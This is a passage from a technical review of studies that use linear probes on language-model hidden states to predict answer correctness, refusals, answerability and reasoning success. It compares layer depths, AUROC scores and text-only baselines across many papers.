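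The decline with model size is unexpected. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a larger model's knowledge is harder to read from a single state with a linear probe. Alternatively, the task itself may get harder. Gemma-4-31B knew 12.9% of the Arabic facts, compared with 6.5% for the 12-billion-parameter version, so its known facts presumably include more obscure ones, which resemble the unknown facts more closely. Three models from two families are too few to settle this. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia test, however, the largest model had the highest score, and the Qwen2.5 models' own yes/no judgement before answering also improves with size.

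### Predicting a refusal instead of an error

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions tended to score lower than the ones the models tried and got wrong. The researchers conclude that the direction also captures confidence, and that models decline to answer only when confidence is very low. Because the graders counted "I don't know" as wrong, part of the AUROC may come from predicting refusals rather than wrong answers.

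Kazei separated refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. Of the 549 questions the model didn't get right, it refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. A probe for telling refusals from wrong answers was most accurate at layer 28, the last layer, where it scored 89.4%. Always guessing "wrong" would score 73.2%. The probe for correctness was most accurate at layer 18.

The peak comes late because, at the last layer, the probe mostly detects the word the model is about to write. Nearly all the refusals open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei passed the probe's direction through the step that turns hidden states into token probabilities, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". The top tokens for the correctness direction formed no such group. Kazei argues that this difference is to be expected because refusing is something the model does, so its state must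 encode the refusal by the time it starts to write, whereas correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, which the model need not represent.

The refusal probe also kept more of its advantage than the correctness probe when compared with the text baselines. It was 16.2 points more accurate than always guessing the more common label and 7.4 points more accurate than the best classifier using only features of the question, so it kept a little under half of its margin. The correctness probe's margin fell from 12.4 points to 2.4, about a fifth of the original. For questions about events before the model's training cutoff, it fell from 32.1 points to 3.0, and for the obscure facts no margin remained.

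However, these shares depend on the grader. Qwen3-1.7B originally graded its own answers. Kazei repeated the analysis with labels from a stricter grader, a Gemini model with web search, and compared the probes with word counts alone. The refusal probe's margin fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8, so the correctness probe now had the larger margin. The claim that this model encodes refusal more clearly than correctness is therefore uncertain.

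In Gemma 2 2B, the refusal probe beat the best text baseline by 16.3 points and peaked at layer 19 of 26. In Llama 3.2 3B, it peaked at the last layer and beat the baseline by only 2.2 points. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, so the question alone is nearly enough to predict a refusal. With refusals excluded, Llama's correctness probe kept most of its lead over the text baselines on TriviaQA (17.7 of 21.3 points), as it did on PopQA.

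### Code, with prompt length removed

Code is a useful case outside trivia because unit tests can decide whether an answer is right without a human or model judge. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 178 of them. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

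Longer task descriptions tend to go with failure, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove it, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state, predicting the entry from the number of tokens in the prompt, and subtracted the prediction:

h′(j) = h(j) − (a(j) + b(j) · n)

Here h(j) is the j-th entry, n is the prompt length, and a(j) and b(j) are the fitted constants. The lines were fitted only to the training tasks, so nothing leaked from the test tasks. A probe on what remained after subtracting the lines still reached 0.842. Three nonlinear models that used length alone did no better than the simple length baseline, so a curved relation between length and success is unlikely to explain the result.

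Prompt length therefore does not explain most of the signal, but task difficulty still could. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not test whether the probe could separate passes from failures within a tier. The experiment also stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe could predict some failures by recognising tasks that need a long program. The reported margin of error, 0.008, is for the average over repeated splits of the same tasks. For a new set of 444 tasks, the standard error would be closer to 0.02.

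### Whether the question has an answer at all

A question such as "What is 84 divided by 0?" has no right answer for any model. Whether a question is answerable depends only on the question, but whether the answer given is correct also depends on the model. A model may get an answerable question wrong or confidently answer an impossible one. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, report models that gave 0 as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined.

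The researchers built 800 pairs of mathematics prompts and 800 pairs of Python prompts. The two prompts in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has a valid answer. To find a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable prompts, they first removed from every hidden state the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary most. They then averaged the remaining hidden states for each kind of prompt and used the difference between the two averages. Across eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this single direction separated the two kinds of prompt with a mean AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.907 without the removal step.

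Unlike most of the studies of correctness, Du and Hu tested difficulty directly. Their method separated hard from easy answerable problems with a score of only 0.61, compared with 0.96 for impossible against possible ones. They also balanced prompt length, so length alone scored 0.498. They do not list wording among the alternative explanations they ruled out, and a zero after a division sign is easy to spot. In Mistral-7B, division by zero scored 0.997, but recognising that a matrix has no inverse, which takes some calculation, scored 0.554, close to chance. A high average can therefore come largely from cases that need little more than recognising a symbol.

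The depth figures come from an earlier pilot with three models and a slightly different probe. In what Du and Hu call Qwen-7B, probably the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC on mathematics was 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and 0.845 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC stayed close to its peak through the last layer. Because the late decline appeared in only one model and concerned answerability, it doesn't show that models encode their own correctness less clearly in the last layers.

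### The depths compared

The studies used different probes, labels and sets of layers, so only large differences in depth between their results are informative. The table counts a model's first layer as layer 1.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Models | Best depth | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia answer correct | Six, 7–70 billion parameters | 47–96% | AUROC 0.73–0.83 |
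| Aijaz and colleagues | Fact known or unknown | Three, 8–31 billion | 50–69% | AUROC 0.89–0.95 |
| Kazei | Answer correct, all questions | Qwen3-1.7B | 64% | 82.4% accuracy |
| Kazei | Answer correct, obscure facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Flat | 80.5% accuracy |
| Kazei | Refusal or wrong answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 89.4% accuracy |
| Di Cicco | Code passes its tests | Qwen3-4B | 83% (nothing below 81% read) | AUROC 0.88 |
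| Du and Hu | Question answerable | Qwen-7B | 61–68% | AUROC 0.96 |
| *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* | Human difficulty rating | Two, 70–72 billion | 48% and 76% | Rank correlation 0.88 |

The best layer for trivia ranges from 47% to 96% of depth, which makes the models look more different than they are. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' curves, the AUROC is low in the early layers and levels off around the midpoint, so small differences after that decide which layer is best. The three curves from Aijaz and colleagues have the same shape. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's correctness probe was within one standard deviation of its peak from layer 10 of 28 to the last layer. Probes for output consistency reach a score of 0.65 much earlier on average, at 7% of depth for retrieval and 28% for reasoning. This is compatible with the plateaus, because a probe can pass that threshold long before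 its score stops rising.

The best layer also depends on the test questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the trivia direction worked best on trivia at layer 77 of 80, on Olympic medals at layer 41 and on simple sums at layer 33. Moving from layer 77 to layer 33 raised the AUROC on sums from 0.835 to 0.979. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was instead later for cities (31) than for trivia (15). Di Cicco's peak is even weaker evidence of location, because the study covered only the last eight of 36 layers, and cross-validated scores across those layers ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878. Di Cicco attributes the slight fall after layer 30 to the last layers' role in predicting the next token, but a difference of 0.005 is too small to need an explanation.

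Probes predict human difficulty ratings best at 48% and 76% of depth in two large models, within the range of the best depths for predicting correctness. A peak in the middle of the network could therefore mean that the probe has found either the model's own chances of success or how hard the question is for everyone.

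## Probes read at the answer and after it

Once a model has written its answer, a probe can also detect which answer it chose. The probe can therefore distinguish a run that answered "Canberra" from one that answered "Sydney", which a probe at the end of the question cannot do. However, the answer's wording and the probability the model gave it also help predict whether it is right, so the probe can now use these cues to succeed without measuring correctness.

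### The tokens that carry the answer

Models often put the answer inside a longer reply, and most early studies probed the last token of that reply or averaged over all of it. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead used a language model to find the exact answer tokens in each reply, those whose replacement would change whether the reply is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The researchers then trained linear probes for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, leaving out replies in which the model refused to answer.

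Orgad and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of layer and token. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probes' AUROC is already high right after the question, falls as the reply begins, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again, though less far, towards the end of the reply. Middle to later layers usually gave the best scores. They saw the same pattern in nearly all their models and datasets.

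The table gives the AUROC for two of the models, with the layer chosen separately for each token on validation data. The last row uses the lowest logit (raw output score) among the model's exact answer tokens instead of a probe.

| What is read | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
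| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Lowest output score in the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Moving the probe from the question to the answer adds 0.20 or more in mathematics but only 0.06 to 0.09 on trivia. So most of what a probe can detect about a trivia answer is available before the model writes it, while in mathematics much more becomes available with the answer. As the last row shows, the output score alone reaches 0.89 for Llama 3 on mathematics, so probing the hidden states adds only 0.06.

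The probes were also worse at identifying errors that the model repeated. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each trivia question and sorted the questions by how the replies varied. A probe on the model's most probable answer identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. This would be expected if the probe mainly detects uncertainty, since a model that keeps repeating an error shows little uncertainty.

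In another test, the probe chose one of the 30 replies. This improved accuracy on all three tasks tested, by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. The researchers conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still write a wrong one. However, one of the groups with large gains contains only questions on which a single wrong answer made up at least half of the replies. A majority vote fails on all of these by definition, so no other rule can do worse. The probe had also learned from many labelled answers, and some of the information it uses to choose may come from them.

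Probes trained on one dataset mostly scored above 0.5 on the others, but this is weak evidence that they generalize, because the researchers used the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. That number cannot fall below 0.5, even for a useless probe. When they subtracted the output scores' performance, the probes' advantage mostly disappeared, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They take this as evidence for several skill-specific signals instead of one general signal of truth.

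### Four kinds of signal in one model

Liu and colleagues compared the hidden states with three other kinds of internal signal in Qwen3.5-9B. They trained the detector on 30,000 multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, and tested it on new multi-hop questions and on three datasets not used in training: PopQA, Natural Questions (real search queries) and TriviaQA. The model answered each question twice, once from memory ("closed-book") and once with relevant passages in the prompt.

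Their detector can use four families of signal at every token:

- the hidden state after one chosen layer
- five numbers that describe the next-token probabilities, such as the probability of the token the model wrote
- the size of what each attention and feed-forward block adds, and how far each addition raises the score of the written token
- how much attention passes between the passage, the question and the answer, and how widely it is spread

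Only the first family depends on a choice of layer. Layer 17 was best in the sweep on validation data. Qwen, the model's developer, lists 32 layers, which puts the peak at 53% of depth. Three in four layers in this model use linear attention, so halfway through it may not correspond to halfway through an older transformer.

The full detector reached an AUROC of 0.839 on closed-book multi-hop questions and 0.932 with passages. Hidden states alone gave 0.834 and 0.929, and the other three families together gave 0.832 and 0.910. On familiar kinds of closed-book questions, a detector therefore works almost as well without layer 17's hidden states. Hidden states matter more on unfamiliar kinds, such as Natural Questions, where they scored 0.795 alone and the other families scored 0.754.

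The strongest competing methods sampled ten extra answers and measured their agreement. On closed-book TriviaQA, where the model is right 71% of the time, the best of these methods scored 0.921 and the detector 0.874. When the model had a passage to read, the detector scored higher. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on Gemma 4, where the sampling methods mostly scored at or below chance because the model often repeated the same refusal or the same short wrong answer. Their detector was best in five of eight comparisons on that model.

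### How much the answer tokens contribute

To find out which tokens the detector depends on, Liu and colleagues retrained it with one part of the text blanked out at a time. Removing the answer tokens usually lowered AUROC the most, but only slightly, from 0.839 to 0.831 closed-book and from 0.932 to 0.919 with passages. On PopQA and Natural Questions with passages, removing the question lowered it slightly more than removing the answer. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the detector relies almost entirely on the answer.

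In the closed-book setting, removing the answer tokens leaves the detector with only the question tokens. Their hidden states cannot depend on anything the model wrote later, but their attention features can, because these include the attention that question tokens receive from the answer. The detector still scored 0.831 on multi-hop questions, so most of the signal there is available before the answer. Removing the question instead gave a score of 0.837. The question and answer evidently carry much of the same information, and when one part of the text can substitute for another, this kind of test cannot show where the signal is concentrated. The answer tokens matter more on TriviaQA, where removing them lowered the closed-book score from 0.874 to 0.842.

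The detector's score can change with the answer. In one example, the model was asked which gemstone "The Moonstone" is in Wilkie Collins's novel. It first answered "Moonstone", and the detector put the probability of a correct answer at 0.57. When given a passage to read, the model answered "Diamond", and the score rose to 0.90.

But the attention signals can also make a wrong answer look correct, because they respond to whether the answer appears word for word in the passage. On Natural Questions, the passages lowered the model's accuracy from 42.7% to 32.5%, and 45.1% of its wrong answers appeared verbatim in the passage. Whenever the attention signals changed the detector's decision on one of those answers, the new decision was wrong.

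### What the wording and the output already reveal

Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same questions as their detector, using only the text of the question, the model's answer and any passage. The simplest classifier used weighted word counts. The largest was a fine-tuned language model with 110 million parameters, compared with 3 to 4 million for the detector.

| Predictor | Multi-hop, closed-book | Natural Questions, closed-book | TriviaQA, closed-book | Multi-hop, passages | Natural Questions, passages | TriviaQA, passages |
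|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.785 | 0.676 | 0.643 | 0.901 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
| Fine-tuned text model | 0.831 | 0.771 | 0.765 | 0.900 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
| Internal signals | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

In the closed-book setting, the fine-tuned text model came within 0.008 of the internal signals on the kind of question it was trained on. On the other datasets, it fell well behind them, and it did worse than plain word counts in the setting with passages. The researchers conclude that the text classifiers learn links between an answer's form and its correctness that hold only within a dataset.

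The mixture of datasets also makes the multi-hop scores look better than they are. With passages, the model correctly answered about half of the MuSiQue questions and about 90% of those from the other two datasets. A predictor given only a question's dataset would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 with passages and 0.63 without. Within single datasets, the internal signals scored 0.83 to 0.95 with passages and 0.79 to 0.84 without, so they carry far more than the dataset's identity. The results on unseen datasets are still the better evidence. They show that internal signals contain something these text classifiers did not learn, but they don't show where in the network the model computes it.

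A second baseline is the model's own output confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for it removed an average of 60.3% of the raw probe signal across 14 models. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training. A high AUROC at an answer token can therefore mostly reflect the probability the model assigned to that token.

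*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses output-side information. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task in which the label depended on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, even though a probe on hidden states alone did better there than on multiple choice. The identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.983 for the Qwen model, which left almost no room for improvement. A probe's score alone is therefore a poor guide to how much new information it provides.

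### A direction from wrong answers to right ones

Armstrong and colleagues first titled their study *Correctness Is a Direction* and later renamed it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The new title reverses the first version's conclusion, but other papers may still cite that version's method and claims about depth.

In the first version, the researchers took fifty questions with a right answer and, usually, three wrong ones. They put each answer after the question and recorded the hidden state h at the last token, scaled to length 1. For each question they computed

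d = h(question, right answer) − average of h(question, wrong answer)

They averaged d over the fifty questions to get what they call a contrastive direction. To answer a new question, they scored each option by how far its hidden state lies along this direction and chose the highest-scoring option.

They compared this with a direction that runs from the question with no answer to the question with the right answer. That direction was more consistent from one question to the next, but it was much worse at choosing answers. In Gemma-2-2B, it picked the right option on 27.6% of ARC-Challenge questions, while the contrastive direction did so on 66.5%. These are school science questions with four options, so guessing gives 25%. The first direction did worse because adding any answer to a question changes the hidden state in much the same way, so a direction that starts from the question alone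 mostly encodes that an answer is present. The contrastive direction removes this shared change by subtracting the wrong answers.

The contrastive direction also beat the baseline, which scored each option by the average log-probability of its tokens after the question. The baseline got 44.4% in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction reached 80% and the baseline 48%.

### Whether the best depth is 56% to 70%

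In the first version, the researchers report that the best depth lies between 56% and 70% in all five models, and they interpret this as a general property of transformers. Their sweep started at a setting of 0.60, so it could not have found an earlier peak. They used validation questions to choose that shallowest setting for Llama-3.2-1B, although a deeper layer scored higher in their full sweep. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.6% at 0.60 and 56.0% at 0.65, so the location of its peak is also uncertain. Gemma-2-2B scored between 62.4% and 67.8% at settings from 0.60 to 0.90.

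Only the two Qwen models have a clear peak. Qwen's model card confirms that the larger one has 28 layers, not the 32 given in the paper. If the researchers' code also uses 32, that model's best layer is at 79% of depth, outside the range they report.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B have another problem. At layer 12 of 16, the highest-scoring option was correct 53.2% of the time, and the lowest-scoring option was correct 54.0% of the time. Unless the scores tie, these are different options, so the percentages cannot add up to more than 100. The researchers suggest that the two directions merge at this layer. A numerical fault seems more likely, and it affects the layer with the highest accuracy in that model's sweep.

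### Whether different tasks have different directions

Armstrong and colleagues also compared the directions from three tasks: ARC-Challenge, biology questions from the MMLU exam collection, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17, and the largest values were 0.31 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.30 in Gemma-2-2B. They infer that models represent correctness separately and nearly independently for different kinds of task, which fits the skill-specific signals that Orgad and colleagues propose.

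Their transfer results make this doubtful for ARC and biology. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology questions by 20.4 points over the baseline, while the biology direction did not raise it. A good estimate of how the model encodes correct biology answers should have done better on those questions than a direction from another task. The biology direction came from only 10 to 30 questions, and noise in either estimate pushes the cosine between them towards zero. Comparing two ARC directions, each estimated from a different set of fifty questions, would show how low the cosine can fall when the task stays the same.

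The case for a separate TruthfulQA direction is stronger. The ARC direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 points or more. The difference may be partly due to style, if true answers in TruthfulQA are usually worded more cautiously than false ones and the direction separates them by wording. A text classifier would test this directly.

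The direction did not help choose among answers that the model wrote itself. On TriviaQA, the researchers generated five answers per question and used the ARC direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's most probable answer. A perfect choice among the five would have given 46.7%. The researchers attribute this to a difference in format, because the direction came from short supplied answers and the model wrote sentences of varying length. The probe that Orgad and colleagues used to choose between answers did improve accuracy, but it was trained on the model's own replies and read at the exact answer token.

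### What changed in the later version

The current version of Armstrong and colleagues' study covers twelve models and compares the direction with the option letter each model gives as its answer. The direction generally did worse, which is why the new title includes "Mostly Not".

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the reversal. In the first version, each option went through the model separately, so neither the direction nor the log-probability score had access to all four together. A model that replies "B" has read all four and can compare them. The early gains over log-probability therefore reflect the weakness of that baseline more than knowledge the model failed to use. They still show that right and wrong answers differ in the hidden states, but not that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's answer does.

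### Forcing a right or a wrong word

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) uses pairs of single-word answers so that length can't reveal which one is correct. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. One asks whether a retired 68-year-old client should choose high-yield bonds at 8% or treasury bonds at 4%. The model processes each question three times, once with the correct word added, once with a plausible wrong word added, and once with nothing added. Because Marín supplies the words, the results concern the correctness of answers given to the model, not answers it produces itself.

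Marín used a linear probe at every layer to distinguish the right runs from the wrong ones. Marín also applied a logit lens, which passes a middle layer's hidden state through the model's final step to show which token already has the highest probability. The lens results were used to calculate the right word's share of the combined probability of the right and wrong words, where 0.5 means no preference. The table gives the layer with the best probe and, for the runs with the wrong word, the layer where the preference for that word is strongest.

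| Model | Best probe depth | Probe accuracy there | Accuracy at last layer | Depth of strongest preference for the wrong word | Right word's share there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 35% | 85% | 76% | 85% | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 82% | 75% | 91% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 78% | 71% | 93% | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 78% | 67% | 100% | 0.08 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 21% | 79% | 72% | 88% | 0.32 |
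| Llama 3.2 1B | 41% | 74% | 62% | 87% | 0.25 |

The probe does best in the first half of the network in five of the six models, and just past the middle in the sixth. These peaks are earlier than most of those for probes read before the answer, and a sweep starting at 60% depth, like Armstrong and colleagues', would have missed all of them. The preference in the output is strongest near the end of the network. This does not conflict with Rana's finding that the coming answer is readable at shallower depths, because the preference can appear before it peaks.

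Despite the paper's title, a share of 0.08 means the model favours the wrong word over the right one by about 11.5 to 1. Marín suggests that the late layers either detect a conflict with the facts or simply favour whichever word is already in the text. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the model is by then predicting what follows the answer, and a word that has just appeared may well appear again. Adding a random, unrelated word would help distinguish between the two explanations, but the study did not include this control.

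Marín subtracts the question-only state from the state in each of the other two runs. At the embedding layer, before any layer has run, the cosine between the two differences is 1.00. They should already point in different directions, because different words have different token vectors. The readings may have come from a later token that both runs share. If so, the probe could still have learned which words tend to be right, even though it scores at chance at this layer. The transfer results suggest that some of what it learned is specific to certain subjects. At the last layer, probes transferred between finance and medicine with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but to or from transport with only 0.52 to 0.74.

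Marín then copied hidden states from the right run into the wrong run, one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2 13B the average effect was about zero. In Mistral 7B it was 0.32 on one type of question, where 1 would mean full recovery of the right word, but the standard deviation was 0.96. Neither result is evidence that a single layer produces the late preference. The mechanism may be spread over many layers, or the test may have missed it.

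*Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a frozen probe moved with the answer the model kept. A probe that tracks the model's current answer can appear to detect truth when that answer is usually right.

### Why distance and decodability can peak at different depths

Some studies measure how far apart the hidden states for right and wrong inputs are, and others measure how well a probe separates them. The two curves need not peak at the same layer. Marín writes the squared distance between a right and a wrong state, for differences of equal length r at an angle θ, as

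distance² = 2r² · (1 − cos θ)

If a later layer doubles the vectors' length r but keeps the angle between them the same, the distance between them doubles. A probe can't separate them any better, though, because everything has been scaled by the same factor. Cosine distance removes this effect by ignoring length, but the difference between right and wrong answers can still point in a different direction for each question.

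Near the last layer, the hidden state largely determines the next word. The difference between a right and a wrong answer may then be the difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney" for one question and between "1882" and "1892" for another. Both differences can be large, but they have little in common, and a linear probe needs one direction that works for all questions. A probe could work better at a middle layer if the differences there are smaller but share more of their direction. This is one possible explanation for why Marín's probes drop 7 to 12 points between their peak and the last layer.

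What counts for a probe is the gap between the two averages along its direction, relative to the spread around them. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 · spread))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. In the first version of Armstrong and colleagues' study, the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 0.034 and the spread about 0.048, which gives 0.69 and matches the measured AUROC of 0.693. Suppose that at a later layer the gap doubled and the spread tripled. The average right and wrong answers would be twice as far apart along that direction, and the AUROC would fall to 0.63.

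## Probes read during multi-step reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. A probe can then read hundreds or thousands of tokens, but it is less clear what "correct" refers to, because a model may reach a wrong intermediate answer and fix it later, or make an early mistake that invalidates the steps after it. A label based on the final answer doesn't show which step failed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) therefore also trains probes on rollout rates. The model continues the same partial solution several times, and the label is the share of continuations that end in the right answer.

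The text itself also contains more clues as it grows, which may include the answer, an expression of doubt or an arithmetic mistake that any reader could spot. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe can partly recover how far through its reasoning a model is. If wrong attempts tend to end sooner than right ones, a probe can use progress to predict the outcome without any information about correctness.

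### Intermediate answers and when to stop

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six open reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought that try several approaches and check them. They split each chain into paragraphs and started a new segment wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively". A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each segment and compared it with the correct one. They joined segments without an answer to a neighbour that had one. The probe, a small neural network that often reduced to a linear one, read the last token of each segment at the last layer only, so the study can't show at what depth the signal appears.

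For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it was above 0.9 on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that test used only 25 problems. In the smaller model, a probe trained on GSM8K transferred well to MATH (0.80) but poorly to the logic puzzles (0.56).

The probe also worked partway through a segment, before the model had written the answer. Its accuracy on MATH peaked at 79%. It was 14% below that peak a tenth of the way through a segment and 10% below it at the midpoint. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because about 77% of this model's MATH segments had a right answer, so always predicting "right" would be about 77% accurate.

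Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a high enough probability of being right. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping every reasoning chain after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to 5 percentage points less accurate for the same reduction in tokens.

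They conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but don't fully use it. The saving shows that the probe is useful. However, the model had learned to imitate the long reasoning chains of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it might continue past a right answer whether or not it uses the signal elsewhere. Their main experiments also include no text classifier, although a segment that ends in a successful check probably reads differently from one that ends in doubt.

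### Predicting success before the first step

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) probed the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They trained a small neural network on each layer and compared it with BERT, which received only the text. They used two models and three sets of mathematics problems, and balanced the data so that half of the solutions were correct.

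| Model | Problems | Probe accuracy | BERT accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 64.7% | 60.1% | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 65.5% | 1.6 |

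The probe was more accurate in all six cases, but most of what it predicted could also be predicted from the text. Each test set had 1,000 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The probe's scores also appear to come from whichever of 33 layers did best on the test set, which makes the smallest differences unreliable.

In Llama, layers 14 and 16 of 32 (44% and 50% of depth) were among the five best layers for all three sets of problems. In Mistral, only layer 18 (56% of depth) was among the five best for all three.

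Probe accuracy didn't always improve later in the reasoning. For Llama on Olympiad problems, it was 76.4% before the first step and 75.9% after the last, while on AQuA it rose from 60.0% to 69.4%. For Mistral on AQuA, it rose from 67.4% to 80.2% in the last tenth of the text. Mistral's wrong solutions there often ended with a claim that the answer options contained a mistake. BERT's accuracy was also highest at the end, at 71.8%, which suggests that such remarks revealed whether the solution was correct.

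*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gap between hidden states and text. After one reasoning step, a probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.787, while a word-count classifier trained on the text of that step scored 0.197 lower. Part of this gap may come from the question's difficulty, because the hidden state also contains information about the question. The 95% interval for the probe's AUROC is also wide, from 0.634 to 0.840.

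### Layers and tokens compared

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) compared layers and token positions in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*. They trained a separate classifier, made of decision trees, for each of the first 32 and last 32 tokens of a solution at layers 17, 25, 29, 31 and 32 of Llama 3.1 8B. Classifiers for the last tokens scored best, but even those for the first few tokens beat chance, most clearly on MATH. No layer was clearly better than the others. This is consistent with the plateaus that pre-answer probes show in the upper half of the network, but it doesn't show where the plateau begins, because the shallowest layer tested is at 53% of depth.

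Their detector, LiLaVe, averages the scores from all five layers and the last 16 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.86 on GSM8K, 0.88 on MATH and 0.93 on linear equations. The model's output probabilities alone gave 0.78, 0.67 and 0.81. The better of two text-only verifiers scored 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90. Both verifiers are language models with 8 billion parameters, trained on more than 250,000 examples, while LiLaVe used about 5,000 per dataset. A detector that reads hidden states can therefore predict correctness with much less training data, but a large text-only verifier can do about as well from the finished solution. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, similarly report that a model of about 2 million parameters, which reads hidden states at the ends of steps, matched or beat a text-only verifier of 55 million in 15 of 16 settings.

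The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also affects these scores. Piotrowski and colleagues trained classifiers on GSM8K solutions sampled at temperature 1.1. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.79 on solutions generated at temperature 0 and 0.91 on those generated at 1.1, probably because random sampling adds errors that are easier to detect. A difference of 0.1 in AUROC between two studies may therefore come from the sampling temperature rather than from the models or layers.

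### Clean and corrupted solutions to the same problem

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer to detect whether a partial solution contained an error they had inserted. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and, for each problem, paired a correct partial solution with one whose first step was wrong. The wrong value was one too high, ten times too high, in the wrong unit, from the wrong operation or based on the wrong percentage. Both versions have the same question, so a probe can't distinguish them by the question's difficulty.

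In each of five model variants, a probe on the best layer had an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.994 at the last token. The best layer was at 39% to 64% of the model's depth. The researchers report that it gets deeper as models get larger, but in their largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, it is at 47%, shallower than in all three Qwen variants. The best layer also changed between runs of the analysis, from layer 22 to 26 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 23 to 20 in Qwen3-4B. Both models have 36 layers.

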